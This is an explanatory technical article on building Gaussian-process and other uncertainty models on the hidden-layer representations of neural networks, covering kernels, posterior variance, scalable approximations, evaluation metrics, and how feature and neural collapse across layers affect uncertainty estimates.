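# Using the hidden layers of a neural network as inputs to uncertainty and Gaussian-process models

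## Hidden layers as feature maps, and how a Gaussian process uses them

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result to the next. The output of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the final answer) is an intermediate description of the input. A second, simpler statistical model can take this output as its own input and estimate how far to trust the network's prediction. The second model is often a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. It can also be a density model, which scores how typical an input looks, or a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's internal activity.

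Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) argue in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* for combining GPs with deep networks, because GPs quantify uncertainty naturally and deep networks are good at learning representations. The better-known alternatives are Bayesian neural networks, which treat the weights as random variables, and ensembles, which train several networks and compare their predictions. Both need a lot of memory and several evaluations for every test input, while a GP on a hidden layer needs one pass through one network. If the GP method also leaves the network's weights unchanged, it is post-hoc and works on networks that someone else has trained.

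### One network, many datasets

A composite model is a chain of functions, each acting on the output of the one before:

$$f = f_{L+1} \circ f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1 .$$

A feed-forward network with $L$ hidden layers has this form, with $f_{L+1}$ as its output layer. The $k$-th intermediate representation of an input $x$ is the vector that the first $k$ layers produce,

$$e_k(x) = (f_k \circ \dots \circ f_1)(x).$$

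In a standard layer, $e_k(x) = \phi(e_{k-1}(x)W_k + b_k)$, where $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, $b_k$ is an offset and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The prediction is $f(x) = f_{L+1}(e_L(x))$. The output layer $f_{L+1}$ receives only $e_L(x)$, so any information about the input that the earlier layers discarded cannot affect the prediction.

Each $e_k$ is a feature map, meaning a function that turns an input into a vector for some further model to work on. To build such a model, one runs every training input $x_i$ through the network once, records the vectors $e_1(x_i), \dots, e_L(x_i)$, and pairs each of them with the known target $y_i$. One training set of $n$ examples thus becomes $L$ training sets,

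$$D_k = \{(e_k(x_i), y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, L.$$

Each hidden layer gives a dataset with the same targets but different inputs. Jimenez and Katzfuss built such datasets from, among others, "bike", a regression benchmark with 17 input variables from the University of California, Irvine repository. Their network had hidden layers of 512, 128, 64, 32 and 16 units, which gave five versions of the data, with each row described by 512 numbers in the first and 16 in the last. They saved these vectors to disk, so they didn't have to run the network on the training points again.

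A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, produces a separate vector at each layer for every token (a piece of text) in the input. The number of tokens varies, so the modeler has to choose how to get one vector per layer. For Chemformer, a transformer that reads molecules as strings of characters, Jimenez and Katzfuss put a token naming the chemical property of interest at the front of each string and took the 512-number vector at that token's position in every layer.

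This approach requires labelled data. The natural choice is the network's own training set, but the developer of a large model may not release it. Jimenez and Katzfuss list this as a limitation of their method and suggest using a smaller validation set instead.

### A kernel on the features is a kernel on the inputs

A GP needs a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that states how similar two inputs are and so how strongly their outputs should be related. A common one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the squared exponential. On the features of layer $k$ it reads

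$$\kappa(e_k(x), e_k(x')) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e_k(x) - e_k(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how widely the function's values can vary, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets roughly how far one must move in feature space before the value can change much.

A valid kernel must be positive semidefinite: for any $n$ points and any real numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the sum of $v_i v_j \kappa$ over all pairs of points must not be negative, because it is the variance of a weighted combination of outputs. If $\kappa$ satisfies this condition for all vectors in the feature space, then $\kappa(e_k(x), e_k(x'))$ is a valid kernel on the original inputs, because the representations $e_k(x_1), \dots, e_k(x_n)$ of any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are themselves $n$ vectors in that space. This holds for any network, even if its layers are discontinuous, badly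 trained or untrained.

Rasmussen and Williams call this construction warping in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). It predates its use with deep networks. Sampson and Guttorp used it in 1992 to model solar radiation in British Columbia. For example, mapping a number $x$ to the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$ and putting an RBF kernel on the pair gives random functions that repeat with period $2\pi$. A person designed that map to make the functions periodic, whereas a network learns its map by training on a prediction task, so the map's notion of similarity is whatever served that task.

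The choice of layer matters because it is part of the choice of kernel, which, according to Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook*, determines almost all of a GP's generalization properties. Jimenez and Katzfuss prove that if every layer up to the $k$-th is one-to-one, then $\lVert e_k(x) - e_k(x')\rVert$ is a proper distance between the original inputs. Symmetry and the triangle inequality hold for any layers, but without the one-to-one condition, different inputs can lie at distance zero.

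### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

A GP is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the values of an unknown function $g$ at each possible feature vector. A mean function, usually set to zero, and the kernel completely specify the GP, which serves as the prior, the distribution over functions before any data. We assume that each target is a function value plus independent Gaussian noise, $y_i = g(e_k(x_i)) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$.

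Targets and unknown function values are then jointly Gaussian, and the rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another gives the prediction in closed form. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training points, $\kappa_*$ the vector of kernel values between a test input $x_*$ and each training point, $\kappa_{**}$ the kernel value of the test input with itself, and $y$ the vector of targets. The chapter *Regression* of the textbook derives the posterior mean and variance of $g$ at the test input:

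$$\mu_* = \kappa_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v_* = \kappa_{**} - \kappa_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \kappa_* .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that reflects how informative the training points are about this location. With an RBF kernel, the entries of $\kappa_*$ go to zero far from all the data, so the variance returns to its prior value. The targets $y$ do not appear in the variance formula, so for fixed kernel settings the variance depends only on where the inputs lie. We call $v_*$ the latent variance because it concerns the noise-free function. A new noisy measurement at the same location has variance $v_* + \sigma^2$.

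The length-scale, the signal variance and the noise variance are hyperparameters, and the usual way to set them is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the observed targets after averaging over all functions in the prior:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2} y^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The term containing $y$ favours settings that fit the data, while the determinant term penalises settings so flexible that they could have fitted almost any data. With $L$ layers, one can repeat the procedure $L$ times, using separate hyperparameters for each dataset $D_k$.

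### A worked example with one training point

Suppose a layer has a single unit, so each input has one feature value, and the only training point has feature value 0 and target 1. The kernel is an RBF with $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1$, and the noise variance is 0.1. Then $K + \sigma^2 I$ equals 1.1. For a test input at feature distance $d$ from the training point, the kernel value is $\kappa = \exp(-d^2/2)$, the mean is $\kappa/1.1$ and the latent variance is $1 - \kappa^2/1.1$.

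| Feature distance $d$ | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Latent variance | Variance of a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Some variance remains at distance 0 because the one measurement there was noisy. At distance 2, the mean is most of the way back to the prior mean of zero, and the training point reduces the prior variance by less than 2%. Changing the training target from 1 to 100 would multiply every mean by 100 and leave both variance columns unchanged.

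Whether a distance of 0.5 counts as near depends on the length-scale. With $\ell = 0.25$, the latent variance at that distance would be 0.98, the value the table shows for distance 2.

These numbers depend on the input only through $d$. A photograph from a domain absent from the network's training data would still get a latent variance of 0.09 if its feature value happened to be 0. Such coincidences become common under feature collapse, when a network maps many distinct inputs to nearly the same vector.

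### The cost of exact prediction, and two ways around it

The formulas require solving linear systems with an $n \times n$ matrix. The textbook's algorithm uses a Cholesky factorisation, which takes about $n^3/6$ operations, and computing the variance at each test input takes another $n^2/2$. Memory grows as $n^2$. In the textbook's robot arm example, which has 44,484 training cases, the full matrix has about two billion entries, or 16 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Rasmussen and Williams instead used an approximation with a subset of 4,096 cases. For a million training points the matrix would take 8 terabytes. The width of the layer matters much less, since it affects only the work of computing each entry.

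Linear kernels are an exception. If the GP is a linear model on the features with a Gaussian prior on its weights, one can instead invert a matrix as wide as the layer, which takes far less computation when the layer has 16 units and the dataset has thousands of rows.

For other kernels there are two main families of shortcut. Inducing-point methods summarise the training set by the function's values at a small number $m$ of representative inputs and route every prediction through those. Nearest-neighbour conditioning keeps the whole training set in storage but predicts each test point from its $m$ closest training points alone, its conditioning set, at a cost of at most order $m^3$ per prediction plus the search for neighbours. (The Vecchia approximation extends the neighbour idea from prediction to the marginal likelihood.)

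*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) recommends inducing points for very large data because they can make the amount of computation independent of $n$. Whether inducing points or neighbour-based methods approximate the full GP better depends on the data. In *Vecchia-Inducing-Points Full-Scale Approximations for Gaussian Processes*, Gyger, Furrer and Sigrist (2025) found inducing points better suited to high-dimensional inputs and smooth kernels. They expect neighbours to do less well in high dimensions, where good neighbours are harder to pick, and therefore combine the two methods. A hidden layer may have hundreds of units, which on this evidence favours inducing points. But if the representations occupy only a thin part of the space, picking good neighbours is easier than the number of units suggests, so it is hard to choose without trying both.

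Small conditioning sets are also sensitive to noise. Arora and Geoga (2026), in *Fast and accurate conditioning for large-scale Gaussian process prediction problems*, warn that measurement noise can severely limit nearest-neighbour prediction. If the one-point example is extended to $m$ training points, all at feature value 0, the latent variance there is $0.1/(m + 0.1)$, which is about 0.09 for one point and 0.01 for ten. Even a very close neighbour passes on its own noise, so the prediction has to average over several neighbours to reduce it.

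Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026) prove the general version in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*. As the training set grows with the number of neighbours $m$ fixed, the mean squared error of their slightly corrected predictor tends to the noise variance times $1 + 1/m$. The noise variance is the unavoidable error, so the limit is twice that error with one neighbour and 0.5% above it with 200, the number that Jimenez and Katzfuss used for some of their chemistry datasets.

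### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise or ambiguity in the process that generates the data, and more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, including a wrong choice of model, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

In a GP, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the latent variance $v_*$ the epistemic part. In the example, a hundred measurements at feature value 0 would reduce the latent variance there to 0.001, while the noise variance would stay at 0.1. The same measurements would barely reduce the latent variance at feature distance 2, which cannot fall below 0.98 without data nearby.

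The division is less clean than the formulas suggest, because the GP has to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the same data. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then refitted the other settings with the length-scale held at a wrong value. At length-scale 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because a wigglier function could pass through nearly every point. At length-scale 3, it rose to 0.89. The same observations were therefore explained as almost pure signal or as mostly noise, depending on the length-scale. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings, but it can only compare the kernels being considered.

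A network can map inputs that were easy to tell apart to the same feature value, and a GP on those features then has to treat any difference in their targets as noise. Suppose two training points both have feature value 0, with targets 1 and −1. Their log marginal likelihood is about −11.1 with noise variance 0.1 and about −3.4 with noise variance 1, so fitting will push the noise estimate up. If both targets were 1, the figures would be −1.5 and −2.7, and the smaller noise variance would fit better. Jimenez and Katzfuss describe this effect in layers that are not one-to-one, where the noise term grows to absorb the differing targets. The noise that the GP reports as irreducible is therefore irreducible only given those features, and a different layer might have explained it.

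A plain neural network does not reliably estimate epistemic uncertainty. A regression network outputs only a single number. A classifier outputs probabilities, usually through the softmax function, which exponentiates one score per class and rescales the results to sum to one. These probabilities can express ambiguity between classes, which is aleatoric uncertainty, but their computation does not include distance from the training data.

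Suppose a two-class network's prediction depends on one feature, with a weight of 2, and all the training values of that feature lie between −1 and 1. At a feature value of 1, the network gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88. At 5, where there are no data, it gives 0.99995. At the same point, a GP with an RBF kernel of length-scale 1 on that feature would have a latent variance close to its prior value. Training does not correct the network's confidence there, because the training loss only measures behaviour at the training points. Many settings of the weights fit those points about equally well but disagree elsewhere, and training returns one of them. In practice, unfamiliar inputs often receive lower probabilities, which makes softmax confidence a reasonable baseline, but training does not ensure this.

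### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any good

Researchers mostly judge these methods by three scores. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative log of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigned to what actually happened, averaged over a test set. Lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and total variance $s^2$, noise included, it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2 s^2}.$$

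The test input at feature distance 2 in the table has a predicted mean of 0.12 and a total variance of 1.08. If its true value is −1, the NLL is 1.54. A model with the same mean but a variance of 0.1 would have an NLL of 6.07. Overestimating the variance also raises the NLL, through the logarithm, but by less.

NLL depends on the units of the target and can be negative, since a density can exceed 1, so a score is mainly useful for comparison with others on the same dataset. Rasmussen and Williams standardise it by subtracting the loss of a trivial model that always predicts the mean and variance of the training targets. On the robot arm dataset, linear regression then scored −1.29 and the approximate GP −2.25. An improvement in NLL may come from better predicted means, better predicted variances or both, so it helps to look at the plain prediction error as well.

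Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of all the answers a classifier gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b \bigr\rvert ,$$

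where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose that out of 100 predictions a classifier makes 60 at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the confident bin and 0.6 in the other, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. The value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins. A low ECE is also no proof of usefulness: a classifier that answers 50% to every question on a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero. For regression, a comparable check is whether the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance, average about 1.

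The remaining score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures how well the model's uncertainty separates out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the training data, from familiar ones. It depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three familiar inputs lie at feature distances 0, 0.5 and 1 from the training point of the worked example, with latent variances 0.09, 0.29 and 0.67, and two OOD inputs lie at distances 0.7 and 2, with variances 0.44 and 0.98. The OOD input has the higher variance in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

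The AUROC depends only on how the variances rank the inputs. Multiplying every variance by 100 would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration, so careful studies report both. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its GP method on calibration and OOD detection. The AUROC also depends on the pair of datasets used. For a network trained on handwritten digits, random noise is much easier to detect as OOD than handwritten letters, so a high AUROC on noise is little evidence that the method can detect letters.

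## What each layer keeps and discards about the input

A hidden layer cannot recover what earlier layers discarded. This is an argument for using the early layers to judge whether an input is familiar, but it holds only for some definitions of information. A layer's usefulness to an uncertainty model also depends on more than the information it keeps.

### The entropy argument and where it fails

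Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, write the argument as a chain of inequalities. The entropy $H(x)$ is, roughly, the average number of bits it takes to identify a randomly drawn input. For a deterministic network they state that

$$H(x) \ge H(e_1(x)) \ge H(e_2(x)) \ge \dots \ge H(e_L(x)).$$

They conclude that uncertainty estimates from deeper layers should be less conservative, meaning slower to flag an input as unfamiliar.

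For discrete inputs the chain is correct, and the proof is short. One can split the joint entropy of an input $x$ and its representation $e$ in two ways, as $H(x) + H(e \mid x)$ or as $H(e) + H(x \mid e)$. The input determines the representation, so $H(e \mid x) = 0$ and

$$H(e) = H(x) - H(x \mid e).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the input that is left once its representation is known, and it cannot be negative. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, each either −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, so its entropy is 2 bits. If a layer outputs only the product of the two numbers, the output's entropy is 1 bit, because each value of the product leaves two possible inputs. An injective (one-to-one) layer keeps both bits, however much it distorts the input.

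In their proof, Postels and colleagues also claim the inequality for differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. That claim is false because differential entropy depends on a variable's scale. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and doubling the number raises its entropy to 1 bit. Doubling every output of a layer with 512 units therefore adds 512 bits but no information. Ordinary weights also stretch and shrink their inputs, so the chain of inequalities does not order the continuous features of a real network. For the same reason, a log density at layer 3 is not comparable with one at layer 10. Uniformly rescaling a single layer does not change how its log densities rank inputs, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

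Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the input, does not depend on units. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it in 2017 to argue that training makes layers gradually discard irrelevant detail. However, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite dataset it equals the input's entropy $H(x)$ whatever the weights are.

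The earlier studies had obtained changing values by binning, which rounds each unit's output to one of a few intervals. Binned estimates depend on the feature's scale. If two equally likely inputs give feature values of 0.31 and 0.34, bins of width 0.1 put them together, and the estimate is 0 bits. Multiplying the feature by 10 puts the values in different bins, and the estimate becomes 1 bit. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes such estimates as geometric rather than information-theoretic, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) repeats the caveat that binned estimates can track how tightly the representations cluster.

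A layer can lose information about a continuous input even when its mutual information with that input is infinite. For example, a layer that keeps the first of two continuous numbers and drops the second still has infinite mutual information with the pair. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore goes too far, for continuous inputs, when it concludes from the infinite values that a tanh network loses no information about its input. Real layers can lose information too. The network that Jimenez and Katzfuss trained on the bike data has 17 inputs and a last hidden layer of 16 units, and no continuous function maps 17-dimensional space one-to-one into 16 dimensions. The common ReLU activation, which replaces every negative number with zero, can also merge inputs. A network that merges some inputs may still separate all the rows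 of its dataset, since these are only a finite set of points.

Texts up to a fixed length also form a finite set. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different representations at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their representations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Some weights can be constructed that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one, and a finite number of gradient steps preserves this. Exceptions need deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same embedding.

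Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in trained models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small at every token position, testing candidate tokens one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the theorem that only one text fits a given set of hidden states, and treats finding that text as a computational problem.

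If a probe on a language model's deep layers fails, the information is therefore probably present in a form that the probe cannot use. In the two-number example, suppose the label is the product of the two numbers. The raw pair determines the label, but a linear classifier on it can get at most three of the four cases right. A layer that outputs both numbers and their product still carries 2 bits, but a linear classifier on that layer can get every case right. A network's layers do something similar on real data. Rangamani and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear classifiers were more accurate on deeper layers.

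A Gaussian process compares inputs by distance, so it can use the information a layer keeps only if that information puts different inputs far enough apart. An injective map guarantees only that different inputs stay a nonzero distance apart. With a length-scale of 1, two points 0.001 apart have a kernel value of 0.9999995, so the Gaussian process makes practically the same prediction for both.

### Sensitivity and smoothness

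A layer suits a distance-based uncertainty model if it has two properties. It is sensitive if a meaningful change in the input always moves the representation by an appreciable amount, and smooth if a small change in the input never moves it far. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two in one condition, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz:

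$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and $d$ is a distance between inputs. The constant $L_1 > 0$ sets the sensitivity, and $L_2$ sets the smoothness.

For a linear layer, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the smallest and largest factors by which the weight matrix stretches any direction. A matrix that doubles one coordinate and multiplies the other by 0.01 is injective, but two inputs that differ only in the second coordinate, by 1, end up 0.01 apart. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that may each halve a distance can together reduce it about a thousandfold.

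The length-scale absorbs any overall change of scale, because multiplying all the features and $\ell$ by the same number gives the same kernel. The important quantity for a GP is therefore the ratio $L_2/L_1$. With $L_1 = 0.01$ and $L_2 = 1$, an input at distance 5 from the only training input can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 5 from it in feature space. In the one-point example, with $\ell = 1$ and noise variance 0.1, its latent variance can then be anything from 0.09 to 1.00. If the feature map isn't smooth, the variance can instead be too high, because a slightly altered copy of a training example may land far from the original and get a variance close to the prior's.

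The condition depends on the distance $d$, which is hard to choose for images or text. The pixel-by-pixel difference between two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. $d$ should be zero or small for changes that do not matter and large for those that do, but nobody can compute such a distance in general. In practice, researchers use the condition to guide the design of methods and seldom verify it directly.

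For language models, a crude distance between two prompts is the number of token positions at which they differ. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, used it to estimate $L_1$ at the layers of several LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, with prompts drawn from a pool of 100,000 texts. The estimates came from the pairs whose representations differed least per changed token. The raw estimates tended to grow with depth, mainly because the vectors get longer. After correction for vector length, they were roughly the same at every layer. They shrank as prompts became longer, so changing one token moves the representation less in a long context. Rounding the activations to 4 bits shrank the estimates markedly and made a few prompts collide (share the same representation), mostly in deeper layers, while rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions. This distance treats replacing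 a token with a synonym and replacing it with its opposite as equal changes, so the results describe sensitivity to wording more than to meaning.

### Feature collapse

A network that is not sensitive enough to changes in its input can map different inputs to nearly the same features, which is called feature collapse. This does the most harm when one of the inputs is in the training data and the other is unlike anything there.

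In the one-point GP example, an unfamiliar input at distance 5 from the training input would have a latent variance of 1.00, the full prior variance, if the GP used the raw input. If the network reduces that distance to 0.05, the kernel value is 0.9988 and the latent variance is $1 - 0.9988^2/1.1 \approx 0.09$. To two decimals, the training input has the same variance and the same posterior mean, 0.91. The GP's calculation is correct for the features it receives, and no change to its kernel settings could separate the two inputs without also making it uncertain about familiar inputs a little way from the training point.

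Ordinary classification training allows feature collapse, because the output layer needs only the information that separates the classes. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that training a network jointly with a GP on top can encourage it. Deep kernel learning adjusts the network's weights to raise the GP's marginal likelihood, or a lower bound on it. Near convergence the data-fit term tends to a constant, so the network can then improve only the determinant term, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert$. This term rises as the representations move together. For two training points with unit signal variance and noise variance 0.1, it is −0.10 if the points are far apart and 0.78 if they coincide. The objective is computed only on training inputs, so it doesn't penalise a network that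 also maps unfamiliar inputs onto the representations of the training data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this collapse with two clusters of points in the plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network flattened the plane to a line and mapped a marked point from an empty region onto one of the classes. They then tested whether the uncertainty of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs, could pick out SVHN, a set of house-number images. One deep kernel method with unconstrained features had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.6%. With a bi-Lipschitz constraint, the AUROC was 0.959 and the accuracy 95.7%. Another method's AUROC was 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different architectures, so the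 constraint may not explain all of the improvement. But the example does show that a classifier can be accurate even when its features have collapsed.

Preserving all distances between inputs can hurt a classifier, because it may keep differences that do not bear on the label and that the classifier should discard. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, by removing examples so that more and more classes became unbalanced. Spectral normalization, a common way of preserving distances during training, raised accuracy when the imbalance was mild or when they removed training examples at random, but significantly lowered it when many classes were unbalanced. They conclude that preserving distances helps if the distances carry information about the labels and hurts otherwise.

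Benkert and colleagues instead let the last layers compress and take the uncertainty from intermediate layers as well. This can work because a weighted sum of the distances between two inputs at all layers, with positive weights, cannot be zero if the distance at the first layer isn't. The first layer must still keep inputs apart, though they found that leaving it unconstrained didn't harm the uncertainty estimates.

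### Neural collapse and how to measure it

To read a layer before it collapses, one has to know where collapse begins. Most studies measure this with quantities from research on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training of a classifier continues after the training error has reached zero, four things tend to happen at the last hidden layer:

- The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean (NC1).
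- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles (NC2).
- The output layer's weights line up with the class means (NC3).
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

Studies of layers mainly use NC1 and NC4. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean representation of class $c$ at some layer and $\mu_G$ the mean of the class means. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ averages $(h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^\top$ over all training examples, where $h$ is an example's representation and $c$ its class. The total covariance $\Sigma_T$ averages $(h - \mu_G)(h - \mu_G)^\top$. The measure is

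$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of all the units. It is the share of the variance that lies within classes, so a value near 0 means that the layer has reduced each class almost to a point. NC4 is usually reported as an accuracy: the share of examples for which the nearest class mean at that layer belongs to the right class.

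Suppose a layer has one unit and there are two classes, with feature values 0.2 and 1.8 for the first class and −0.2 and −1.8 for the second. The within-class variance is 0.64 and the total variance is 1.64, so NC1, their ratio, is 0.39. Every point is closest to its own class mean, so NC4 accuracy is 100%. If the next layer moves the values to 0.9 and 1.1 for the first class and −0.9 and −1.1 for the second, NC1 falls to 0.01. NC4 accuracy stays at 100%, but a GP on the second layer's features has much less information for telling typical members of a class from unusual ones.

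### Collapse below the last layer

In classifiers, collapse often starts several layers before the output. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four small image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and measured all four conditions at every layer. They counted a layer as collapsed if its NC1 was below about 0.2, whereas the original definition requires within-class variation to vanish. In networks whose last layer collapsed, NC1 stayed low from an earlier layer through to the output. In those layers the nearest-class-mean rule matched the accuracy of the whole network. The effective number of dimensions along which a class varied (its stable rank) first rose with depth and then fell.

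A further experiment tested whether the collapsed layers learn anything that accuracy depends on. In a ten-layer fully connected network, the weights of the top layers were replaced with fixed matrices of the symmetrical form that neural collapse predicts, and only the layers below were trained. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not hurt accuracy on MNIST or FashionMNIST, but also fixing any of layers 2 to 6 did. In that network, roughly the last four layers add little that a nearest-mean classifier could not already use, and they are the riskiest layers to use for estimating uncertainty.

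A collapsed layer can still keep differences between inputs of the same class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that the structure of the input data helps determine the fine detail of the representations, beyond what neural collapse predicts. A layer that counts as collapsed under a threshold of 0.2 can also have up to a fifth of its variance within classes. Whether a GP can use this variation depends on its length-scale, because a length-scale fitted to the distances between classes will smooth over the much smaller distances within them.

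Regression networks have no classes, so the definition needs changing. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, treat the variation that predicts the target as signal and the rest as noise. For a network with $t$ target variables, they take the $t$ directions in which a layer's features vary most, as the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute the share of the variance that lies outside them:

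$$\mathrm{NRC1} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(U^\top \Sigma\, U)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. The other three conditions require the features to line up with the targets, the weights to line up with the features, and a linear model on the layer to predict the targets about as well as the whole network does.

| Task | Targets | Examples | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
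| Control of simulated robots (Swimmer, Reacher) | 2 | 1,000 each | 8 fully connected layers |
| Control of a simulated robot (Hopper) | 3 | 5,000 | 8 fully connected layers |
| Speed and steering angle from driving images (Carla2D) | 2 | 50,000 | ResNet-18 |
| Age from a photograph of a face (UTKFace) | 1 | 25,000 | ResNet-34 |
| Running time of a program on a graphics chip (SGEMM) | 4 | 240,000 | 8 fully connected layers |

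On these tasks the four conditions appeared together in the layers near the output, not only in the last one. The features in these layers could collapse to fewer dimensions than there were targets. In SGEMM, where the four targets are repeated measurements of the same running time, the features of the collapsed layers varied along essentially one direction. In an artificial task whose ten targets depended on two underlying quantities, the features collapsed to two dimensions.

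This loss is severe for an uncertainty model. If a layer of the age network has fully collapsed, the representations of all faces lie close to a line, and their position along it gives the predicted age. If the network predicts 40 for a picture of a statue, the picture's representation lies among those of 40-year-olds, so a GP on that layer gives it a low variance.

Collapse also depends on how the network was trained. Rangamani and Unal varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On Carla2D, a ResNet-18 collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. Networks with 0.0005 or less did not fully collapse, although their training and test losses were low. On artificial data, too strong a penalty produced collapse but also worse predictions. Someone who downloads a trained network often doesn't know its training settings, so measuring collapse is safer than inferring it from the architecture or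 the accuracy.

### Neural collapse is not feature collapse

The measures above describe training examples, while feature collapse can involve any inputs, including ones that no dataset contains. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections*, Jimenez and Katzfuss call neural collapse and feature collapse closely related but distinct, and use NC1 as a stand-in for feature collapse when they choose a layer. This is reasonable because a layer that has removed most differences within classes has probably removed many other differences that do not affect the class. But a layer can show either kind of collapse without the other.

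Suppose a layer maps every training example of one class to −1 and every example of the other to 1, so that NC1 is 0. If an unfamiliar input maps to 0, a GP with length-scale 0.25 gives it a latent variance of about 1 and correctly flags it, despite complete neural collapse. If the unfamiliar input maps to 1 instead, its variance is below 0.1. NC1 is the same in both cases because it is computed only from training examples.

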